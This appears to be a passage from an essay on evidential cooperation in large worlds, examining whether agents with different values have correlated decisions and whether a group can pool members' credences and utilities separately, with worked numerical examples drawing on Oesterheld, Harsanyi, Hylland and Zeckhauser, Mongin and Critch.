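| 20 points | 1 point | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| 20 points | 0.1 points | 200,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |

These figures are invented, but they show that ECL doesn't need values and ways of deciding to be fully independent. In the second row, a music-lover's choice gives her twenty times as much evidence about what other music-lovers will choose as about what garden-lovers will choose, and she should still cooperate if the gains are large. As in Finnveden's example with paperclips and staples, only the ratio between the two amounts of evidence matters.

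The margin is narrower in an example from *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*. Out of a million agents, 10,000 share your values. Each agent can spend $1 on its own values or divide $3 equally among the values of all million agents. Your choice changes the probability that another agent makes the same choice by 0.002 if it shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't.

If you keep the dollar, your values get about $21, made up of that dollar and about $20 from like-minded agents who do the same. If you cooperate by dividing the $3, your values get about $30, of which $29.70 comes from agents with other values. Cooperating is therefore better by about $9. But if your link to those agents were 0.0006 instead of 0.001, cooperating would bring in only about $18, and keeping the dollar would be better. With these payoffs, cooperating is better only if your link to agents with other values (r)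 is at least about a third of your link to like-minded agents (q).

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* calls the size of this ratio "highly contested" and doesn't commit to a range, though Nguyen personally thinks the ratio is high enough. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Oesterheld roughly estimated the overall benefit in conversation. He said that acting on ECL is about as good for his values as if everyone in his position who shares those values had 1.5 to 5 times the resources. In a model as simple as the one with music and gardens, r could then be a third lower than he thinks (for a factor of 1.5) or four fifths lower (for a factor of 5) before the benefit would disappear.

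### Oesterheld's case for separation

Oesterheld defends step 3 against a worry based on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. Some moral realists think that any rational agent who investigates morality will discover these facts and come to care about them. If using the right decision theory is a large part of being rational, perhaps everyone who uses it will end up with the same values. They would then have nothing to exchange, although they might still need to coordinate.

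He replies, first, that agents don't need the correct decision theory to cooperate in this way, since several different theories recommend it. Second, he says that we don't observe the convergence. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who both write about these subjects, agree that a decision theory should consider more than what an act causes, but they have very different values.

Oesterheld's third reply is that decision theories are about how to achieve goals, not which goals to have. He imagines a donation game for twenty sadists who enjoy nothing but torturing people and receive hours with a victim instead of dollars. If they decide in similar ways, each should cooperate, because they would all then get more time with victims. Morally, they should defect. Someone could combine the correct decision theory with the correct morality into a theory on which they should defect,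 but a sadist would have no reason to adopt it, because it would make her worse at getting what she wants. Oesterheld concludes that values and decision theories are "orthogonal", and that agents with a variety of values will therefore decide much as we do.

The sadists are good evidence that an agent can combine terrible values with a sophisticated decision rule, but we can't infer from them how often actual agents do. Oesterheld accepts that values and decision rules may be correlated in practice, but he thinks the correlation is very unlikely to be strong enough to make much difference. Neither the sadists nor the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Tomasik supports this estimate very strongly. Two people who both reject CDT may still differ in most of the ways that would affect whether they accept ECL.

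Some of the correlation follows from Oesterheld's conditions for taking part in ECL. An agent must care about the state of the world, including places she will never see, and not just about her own acts or experiences. Others must be able to work out what she values and have some power to promote it, and everybody must gain from the exchange. So even if every set of values were equally common among followers of EDT, some would be more common than others among those who took part.

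The first condition may exclude fewer people than it seems to. Oesterheld cites a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers called themselves consequentialists, people who judge acts by their results. But 68.2 per cent said they would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, which suggests that many of the others also care about results.

The second condition is harder to apply. Suppose a man ignores distant universes because the idea seems absurd to him. He may have a low credence that they exist, or he may not care what happens in them. Oesterheld doubts that there is a clear practical difference between a belief and a preference when the belief has no testable consequences. If there isn't, we can't say whether the man has unsuitable values or whether his reasoning led him not to cooperate.

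In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden similarly selects among values when he considers who should control humanity's future resources. He thinks that if we accept ECL, we should generally welcome influence for any values that concern the universe as a whole, since our choices might be correlated with those of distant people who hold them. But he restricts this to values compatible with good decision-theoretic reasoning, and he suspects the change makes little difference in practice.

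### Why would two strangers be linked?

One argument against step 3 is that if a woman learns that a stranger's choices are linked to hers, she should become more confident that the stranger shares her values. When two languages have the same elaborate system of verb endings, we usually assume that they descend from a common ancestor, because it would be a strange coincidence if they had developed it separately. Similarly, if two agents reason so alike that one's choice is evidence about the other's, they probably have similar biology, upbringings or cultures, which also shape what people care about.

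This seems right, but people with the same origins often disagree about what matters. Suppose a woman is linked only to 10,000 agents from backgrounds much like hers, and 90 per cent of them share her values. Suppose her cooperating raises the probability that each of them cooperates by 20 percentage points, whatever they value. If she cooperates, she should expect 1,800 more of the agents who share her values to give up a unit each, and 200 more of the others to help her. She gains if each act of help is worth more than nine units to her. ECL therefore needs larger gains from cooperation when the linked agents have shared origins, but it can still work when the gains are as large as in Oesterheld's example.

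A related argument is that agents are linked only if they have similar evidence and draw similar conclusions from it, as well as having a similar decision rule. A woman who hears about ECL from a friend over dinner might be persuaded, but dismiss it if she first heard about it from a rude stranger after sleeping badly. If such small things can change her mind, her choice is weak evidence even about what she would have done on another day. It must be weaker evidence still about what somebody on another planet would do, since that person differs from her in thousands of other ways.

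Since only the ratio of q to r matters, this kind of randomness does no damage if it weakens both links in the same proportion. It is more serious if most of the agents who share her values also resemble her in other ways, because she then remains noticeably linked only to them. Large enough gains might make up for a tiny r, but she still has to estimate r, and if she can't tell a hundredth of a point from a ten-thousandth, her decision may depend on a number she has more or less made up.

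### When values affect the decision itself

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that ECL may give no practical guidance to humans and early AIs, and probably none to advanced superintelligences. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. He later wrote that he thinks the case "basically holds up".

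Whether values affect the link between one agent's choice and another's depends partly on what an agent takes herself to be. An agent who regards herself as an algorithm may treat her values as one of its inputs and think that she is choosing for everyone who runs it, whatever they want. DiGiovanni, discussing other problems in decision theory, objects that this is a substantive claim that she is something over and above one particular being in the physical world, not just a more general way of looking at things. If she thinks of herself as that particular being, she needs some other reason to believe that strangers with different values will choose as she does.

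Agents who follow the same rule can also choose differently because their values differ. Suppose each garden-lover's help is worth 100 to music-lovers, as before, but each music-lover's help is worth only 2 to garden-lovers. Either of them still loses 1 by helping. Both groups initially think that q is 20 points and r is 5. For a music-lover, 5 × 100 is far more than 20, so she is inclined to cooperate. For a garden-lover, 5 × 2 is less than 20, so she declines. Once the music-lover realises that garden-lovers will decline whatever she does, her own choice is no longer evidence about theirs, so r falls to zero and she declines too.

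Nobody in this example has reasoned badly or used an unusual decision rule. The two groups might still find a different exchange, in which the music-lovers do more for each unit they receive. But if they first estimated the link between their decisions based on the fact that they all follow EDT, their estimate was too high because it ignored what each of them stood to gain.

*Humans do acausal coordination all the time* describes a common justification for voting in a large election, which assumes that people with similar values make similar decisions. One vote almost never decides the result, but a voter may think that people who share her views are similarly inclined to vote. If she votes, she can expect more of them to vote too, and together they might win.

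This reasoning works only if she is more closely linked to her own side than to the other. Suppose each side has 10,000 supporters and her decision to vote raises the probability that each of them votes by 2 points. She should then expect about 200 more votes for each candidate, which cancel out. If her decision raises the probability for each opponent by only 1 point, her side gains about 100 votes overall. So anyone persuaded by this argument already believes that q is larger than r, at least for voting.

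An advocate of ECL can answer that voting is a bad guide to ECL. People vote partly because they like a candidate or fear her opponent, and those feelings differ between the two sides. The argument for ECL is much more abstract and mentions no particular values, so sympathy for it might depend less on a person's values. But somebody who accepts it then has to spend money or time on goals she doesn't share, and her feelings about those goals could easily affect whether she does.

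### Can a general commitment keep the link?

Supporters of ECL expect agents with different values to decide alike for several reasons. One, given in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, is that good reasoning tends to converge. Capable agents should approach the one objectively rational way to reason, if it exists. Otherwise, successful agents will still tend to reason in similarly effective ways. Some of these agents will cooperate with exact copies of themselves, and some of those will discover something like ECL.

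This would link agents with many different values, provided success requires accepting ECL or at least doesn't discourage it. That is less certain for ECL than for arithmetic, because an agent who gets her sums wrong soon finds out, while an agent who wrongly rejects ECL never sees the help she could have expected.

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts that there may be several clusters of agents, with decisions correlated within each cluster but not between clusters. Oesterheld had already asked whether cooperators would form such groups, especially if correlations are strongest between agents with the same values. Cooperation must offer larger gains to be worthwhile when correlations are weaker, so an agent with many kinds of potential partner may do best to concentrate on helping those whose decisions are most correlated with hers. If most of them already share her values,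 ECL gives her little reason to help agents with different values.

The evidential links between agents' choices need not be mutual. In a case from *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's and Charlie's about Alice's. The FAQ's tentative view is that Alice should help Charlie's values, not Bob's. If everyone follows the policy of helping the person whose choice is evidence about their own, Alice helps Charlie, and her doing so is evidence that Bob follows the policy too and so helps her. If everyone instead helped the person about whom their own choice was evidence, Bob would help Charlie rather than Alice.

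The main reply to the worry that agents' situations and options differ too much is that they can all make the same general commitment. Each would promise to do her best from then on for the combined values of everyone she cooperates with in this way. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* expresses optimism that many agents would find this commitment natural, can bind themselves to it, and are in similar enough positions when they consider it. If so, they can cooperate even if one later builds concert halls and another plants trees.

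One reader replies that intending to do something doesn't make one's future self do it. Suppose a man makes the commitment today and next year gets a chance to do a great deal for other values by giving up some of what he values himself. By then, he is deciding only whether to take that chance. His choice is evidence about what others do in similar situations, but it may not be evidence about whether distant agents made a general commitment. He could try to change himself today, for example by joining a community with different values. But that falls well short of the full commitment, and the details of his plan would be so peculiar to him that few distant agents would be deciding about anything similar. He might also regret the change if he later rejected the argument that led him to make it.

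An updateless agent would keep to the general policy anyway, and so would anyone who can bind themselves to it. For ordinary people, the reply therefore also depends on agents being similar in how reliably they keep commitments that no longer appeal to them.

Another reader notes that thinking about ECL can itself break the link between two people's decisions. If one of them cooperates because of ECL, her choice is no longer good evidence about what the other, who has never heard of it, will do, even if they have decided alike all their lives. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* similarly says that an agent may be able to use only a small fraction of the total link between her decisions and those of others. For example, a woman might learn a lot about a stranger from how she herself does crosswords or plans a holiday, but nothing about whether the stranger will help distant gardens.

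The decisions of copies of a language model could be linked more closely than those of people with different goals ever are. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* imagines three copies that receive almost identical prompts, which differ only in the role they assign to each copy. The copies therefore have different payoffs but decide in almost the same way. For models that developers train separately, researchers would have to measure the link. In the discussion of *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, one contributor suggests using decision-theory benchmarks to study how models' stated views and behaviour change under different conditions, and how their competence in decision theory grows with size compared with their other abilities. To test step 3, experimenters would also have to vary the models' values. If a model kept its answers to Newcomb's problem after training that changed its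 goals, this would be some evidence that decision theory and goals can vary separately in such systems. If larger models agreed with each other more, whatever their goals, that would support the claim that good reasoning converges.

### Helping values that nobody knows

A woman can't help agents with other values without some idea of what they want, even if many of them decide as she does. Oesterheld discusses Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile, meaning that a small omission can ruin an attempt to promote them. In Yudkowsky's example, a powerful mind gets almost everything about human values right but leaves out boredom, so it repeats one perfect experience forever. If alien values are equally fragile, an attempt to promote them from a distance could easily be worthless.

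Oesterheld answers that people help each other all the time, though hardly anyone can describe even their own values in detail. We can also make educated guesses about others' values from how evolution and culture shape what creatures care about. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* says that humans probably can't work out the exact values of an alien civilisation, but suggests that agents who think about ECL tend to prefer more resources to fewer, and so would welcome more chances to trade. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* recommends leaving the details to our better-informed successors and, for now, choosing actions that would suit a wide range of values without doing much harm to our own.

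Suppose that, in the example with music and gardens, only one attempt in twenty does any good for the values it was meant to help, and the rest do nothing. An act that would have produced 100 units is then worth 5 on average, so r has to be more than q/5 instead of q/100. If a successful act produces only 2 units, its average value is 0.1, and r has to be more than ten times q. So ignorance about values makes ECL harder to justify but doesn't always defeat it, and less ignorance is needed to cancel the possible gains when they are small.

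How hard an agent tries to find out what others value is also evidence of how hard they try to do the same. Oesterheld contrasts this with ordinary cooperation, where an agent can benefit from seeming helpful without being so. If a woman often talks about cooperating but never checks whether her projects help anyone, she should expect linked agents to treat her values the same way.

The argument about shared origins raises a harder problem. Studying evolution might tell her what intelligent creatures value on average, but the agents she is linked to may not be average. If they all come from backgrounds like hers, the ones who disagree with her probably do so in particular ways, and the values of other evolved creatures could be a poor guide to theirs. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* replies that even a narrow group of partners might have values roughly like those of a larger group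 that is easier to study. That could be true, but we can't say how likely it is without knowing why some agents are linked to her and others aren't. Until we know that, the safest projects are ones that nearly any agent would welcome, and she might have supported many of those anyway.

### Partners who are unsure about each other

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), Johannes Treutlein treats ECL as bargaining with incomplete information, in which agents are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. An agent comparing q and r therefore has to consider what her potential partners believe about her as well as what she believes about them.

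For example, suppose that music-lovers and garden-lovers are linked as closely to members of the other group as to members of their own, and that giving up one unit again provides help worth 100 to the other group. Music-lovers are common throughout the universe, and garden-lovers are certain that there are a million of them. But music-lovers have a credence of only 0.005 that any garden-lovers exist. If there are any, there are a million. A music-lover values the help she might get at 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 for each unit that she and her allies give up, so she sticks to music. A garden-lover can work this out, so she expects no help from music-lovers and sticks to gardens. Both groups would have gained from the exchange, and they reason in the same way, but they don't cooperate because one group doubts that the other exists.

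## Can agents making a joint plan pool their beliefs and values separately?

The music-lovers and garden-lovers missed a good exchange because only one group was sure that the other existed. If two such groups could meet and agree on one plan, they would have to decide whose credences and utilities to base it on. They might pool these separately, by averaging the members' credences, adding up their utilities and choosing the plan with the highest expected utility. Together they would then decide as a single rational person does. Everyone's evidence would affect their forecasts, and everyone's wishes would affect only their goals.

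In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group's utility for an outcome must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if two conditions hold. First, the group and all its members maximise expected utility using the same probabilities. Second, the group prefers one plan to another whenever all its members do, and is indifferent whenever they all are, which economists call the Pareto principle.

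This is because the group's score for a plan can depend only on each member's expected utility from it. If the members toss a coin to choose between two plans, each member's expected utility is the average of her expected utilities from the two plans, and the group's score is the average of its scores for them. Apart from an added constant, only a weighted sum has this property. Oesterheld similarly thinks that distant agents who cooperate should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities.

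The argument fails if the members have different credences. The group's score then comes from the group's credences and each member's score from her own, so the group's score need not depend only on the members' scores. It is reasonable to assume that members share probabilities for coins and dice, but *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) notes that it isn't clear whether objective probabilities exist for events like a financial crisis in 2060.

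### A project that both neighbours want

Ann and Bob share a sloping lawn and are thinking of digging it up to grow vegetables. Ann would get the bottom half, which does well only in a wet summer, and Bob the top half, which does well only in a dry one. Ann's credence in a wet summer is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1. The table gives the value of the project to each of them, compared with keeping the lawn.

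| | Wet summer | Dry summer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.7 |
| Bob | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.7 |
| Total | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2, whatever the group's credence |

Both agents want the project. But their utilities add up to −0.2 in either kind of summer, so a group that pools credences and utilities separately rejects it.

Giving their utilities unequal weights doesn't help much. The project amounts to a bet in which each of them wins or loses 1 and also pays a cost of 0.1. Suppose the cost to each is c instead. Ann and Bob then each expect 0.8 − c, so they both want the project whenever c is below 0.8. If the group gives Ann's utilities a weight of w and Bob's 1 − w, and has a credence of p in a wet summer, its score for the project is

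(2p − 1)(2w − 1) − c

To accept every such project that they both want, the group needs the product of the two brackets to be at least 0.8. Any average of their credences lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so the product reaches 0.8 only if p is 0.9 and w is 1, or p is 0.1 and w is 0. The group therefore has to adopt one neighbour's credences and ignore the other's utilities.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved a similar result for every method of pooling, not just averages. They considered groups that maximise expected utility and meet four conditions:

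- The group's credences depend only on its members' credences.
- The group's utilities depend only on its members' utilities.
- If all the members have the same credences, the group adopts them.
- The group never chooses an act when another would be better for some members, by their own lights, and worse for none.

Only a group in which one member dictates the credences can meet all four.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

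Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that we should give up the fourth condition. He calls an agreement spurious when people prefer the same thing for conflicting reasons. In his main example, a poor country is deciding whether to let an international organisation build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people are eager for the old way of life to end, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring in foreign goods and customs that will end it. The others love the old way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the starker example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

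Mongin thinks that a bare preference gives an impartial observer no reason to approve of such a plan, so she has to consider why people have the preference. Ann wants to dig up the lawn because she expects a wet summer, and Bob because he expects a dry one. The observer can't accept both reasons, and the Pareto principle gives her no way to choose between them. So their agreement doesn't oblige her to approve or disapprove.

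His case is stronger if Ann and Bob sign up to a hundred such projects, each on a different question, and each person turns out to be right on half of them. Each then gains 50 × 0.9 and loses 50 × 1.1, and ends up 10 worse off. Someone who could foresee this would have good reason to stop them. But Ann and Bob each expect to be right on ninety of the questions. An observer who knows no more than they do would find it hard to justify refusing them something that both want and that affects nobody else.

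Mongin considers a weaker Pareto principle, on which the observer must respect an agreement only if people also agree about the credences and utilities behind it. This would avoid the impossibility results, but he rejects it because even an agreement about credences can mislead. Suppose a tenth of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately, and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball will say 0.1, because the number is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 0.1, averaging their credences gives 0.1, but the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so she should be certain that the number was even.

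In this case the two people would correct themselves as soon as they heard each other's answers, so the problem comes from averaging before they have talked. Another problem is that when new evidence arrives, the result depends on whether people average before or after updating on it. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain before 80 per cent of wet summers and 20 per cent of dry ones. If Ann and Bob average their credences and then update on a forecast of rain, the group's credence in a wet summer rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If they update first, Ann's credence becomes about 0.97 and Bob's about 0.31, which average only 0.64.

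They can avoid this by pooling geometrically, which here means multiplying Ann's odds by Bob's and taking the square root. The group's odds are then 1 to 1 before the forecast and 4 to 1 after it, whether they pool first or update first. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) proves that, under some mild conditions, a group can maximise expected utility and update properly over time only if it adds its members' utilities and pools their credences geometrically. A group that pools this way may still have to overrule its members. If it gives Ann's and Bob's utilities equal weight, it will still turn down the vegetables.

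### Letting each party use its own beliefs

The opposite response is to keep the Pareto principle and stop looking for a single set of group credences. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, takes this approach to two parties who are building a machine to act for both of them. He looks for policies that are efficient, meaning that no other policy is better for both parties by their own lights. If the parties can also choose between policies at random, the efficient ones are those that maximise

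w₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂. Here E₁[U₁] is the first party's expected utility, calculated with the first party's own credences, and E₂[U₂] is the same for the second. With equal weights, the vegetable project scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7, so the policy includes it.

Critch shows that such a policy gradually gives more weight to whichever party made better predictions. A party's weight is proportional to its starting weight multiplied by the probability it had given to everything the machine has observed so far.

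Suppose Ann and Bob also own two crates of wine, and have to divide one before the summer and one after it. Each values a whole crate at 30, half a crate at 20 and none at 0, which are the utilities that Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give to two people dividing a cake. Ann and Bob start with equal weights. After a wet summer, Ann's weight is proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. After a dry one, these are reversed. The scores for each way of dividing a crate are:

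| | First crate | Second crate, after a wet summer | Second crate, after a dry summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Ann | 15 | 27 | 3 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 15 | 3 | 27 |

So they share the first crate, and whoever was right about the summer gets the second. Beforehand, each expects 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 47 from this plan, but only 40 from sharing both crates. Critch and Russell prove that in cases like the second crate, a plan with fixed weights can't do as well for both people. If Ann's weight stays between a third and two thirds, they always share, and if it stays above two thirds, she gets the whole crate even after a dry summer.

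If the two agents had the same credences, every observation would multiply both weights by the same number. The ratio of the weights would then stay the same, and the policy would maximise a fixed weighted sum of the agents' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

The weights change by the same arithmetic as credences do under conditionalisation. It is as if whoever follows the plan started with a credence of 1/2 both that Ann is right about the weather and that her utilities are the ones to satisfy, and a credence of 1/2 that both are true of Bob instead. Critch calls this link between facts and values a fiction, but he suggests that a person who decided this way might feel she was discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

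Bob may regret the plan after a wet summer, when he agrees with Ann about the weather but has to give up a crate he could have shared. Like an updateless agent, he would be following a policy that looked best by his old credences. Critch and Russell accept that such contracts work only if the parties remain willing to honour them once the implicit bets are settled.

Critch also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has already learned what it can from the disagreement, which rules out cases like the urn. In real negotiations, one side often has evidence that would be valuable to the other. Either side may also misreport its beliefs or exaggerate how much a decision affects it. Efficiency doesn't determine the starting weights either. A plan that serves only Ann can be efficient, but Bob will refuse it if he can do better alone.

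### Can a party hand over its values?

All these proposals assume that we know each party's credences and utilities. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, argues that people can't in practice separate their values from their credences and pass the values on. He is writing about scientific advice, and he thinks that two proposals from other philosophers can't work: that scientists should tell the public which values influenced their results, and that the public should give scientists a list of values to use.

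Suppose you ask an expert on the speed of trucks whether you have time to cross the road. To say yes or no, she has to estimate when the truck will arrive and weigh the harm of being hit against the drawback of not crossing. She may not know how much each contributed to her answer, and you can't work it out from her advice alone.

Winsberg adds that the list would have to be enormously long. Researchers who modelled a minimum price for alcohol in South Africa divided drinkers into five groups by wealth. With ten groups, they could have seen whether the policy would move money from the poorest tenth to the next poorest. Whether the model should include that detail depends on how much one minds such a transfer compared with the lives the policy might save, and how much less one minds it if it happens in thirty years. The researchers made many other such choices, each involving its own comparisons.

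This problem differs from the one Hylland and Zeckhauser found. Ann and Bob know each other's credences and utilities exactly, and pooling them still leads to a plan that both think is worse than another. Winsberg also says only that values can't be separated from credences in practice, and accepts that they are different things.

In practice, a rough account of someone's values can be enough for you to trust their advice. In one of Winsberg's examples, the expert values your life 1,234 times as much as your getting across the road, and you value it 1,269 times as much. He points out that you can't work out what she would have advised if she had shared your values exactly. But she should tell you to cross if her credence that the truck will hit you is below 1 in 1,235, and you would want the limit to be 1 in 1,270, so her advice is wrong for you only if her credence falls between the two.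 Winsberg agrees that you could probably trust someone whose values were this close to yours.

His argument is a bigger problem for separate pooling than for Critch's approach. Ann and Bob can't average their credences and add their utilities unless each of them has specified the two separately. To find an efficient plan, they only have to say how good each complete plan seems to them overall, so for the vegetables each can just report 0.7. This becomes much harder when a plan has to cover years of unforeseen events. They would then want to leave decisions to somebody else, who would need to know what each of them believes and wants.

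### If the line is a matter of representation

As with the stallholder, we can redescribe Ann and Bob by adjusting their credences and utilities together, without changing any of their choices. On the new description, they both have a credence of 1/2 in a wet summer, but any given outcome matters nine times as much to Ann in a wet summer as in a dry one, and the reverse is true of Bob.

| | Wet summer (credence 0.5) | Dry summer (credence 0.5) | Expected utility |
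|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.62 | −0.22 | 0.7 |
| Bob | −0.22 | 1.62 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The total was −0.2 in each kind of summer and is now 1.4, so a group that pools separately now accepts the project it rejected before. Separate pooling therefore has a definite result only if there is a fact about which description is right.

The plan for the wine is the same on either description. On the first, Ann gets the second crate after a wet summer because she predicted it. On the second, she and Bob made the same predictions, and she gets the crate because she cares more about what she has after a wet summer. Ann and Bob could sign the contract without agreeing on which explanation is correct, because a plan's efficiency depends only on how each of them ranks complete plans.

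If there is a fact about their credences, we can't remove the conflict between their beliefs by choosing a convenient description. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* allows utilities to vary with the state but assumes that we can identify them. In that setting, it finds that very restrictive conditions must hold for two people who maximise expected utility to reach a compromise that also maximises expected utility and satisfies the Pareto principle.

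Ann and Bob would also have a reason to look at the rainfall records before signing anything. Suppose the records show that half of all summers are wet, and both change their credence to 1/2. Each now expects 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 1.1 = −0.1 from the vegetables, so they keep the lawn. We could still say that Ann's credence was 1/2 from the start and that she cared more about wet summers. But to explain her change of mind, we would then have to say that the records lowered her credence in a wet summer from 0.5 to 0.1, which would be a strange conclusion to draw from equal numbers of wet and dry summers.
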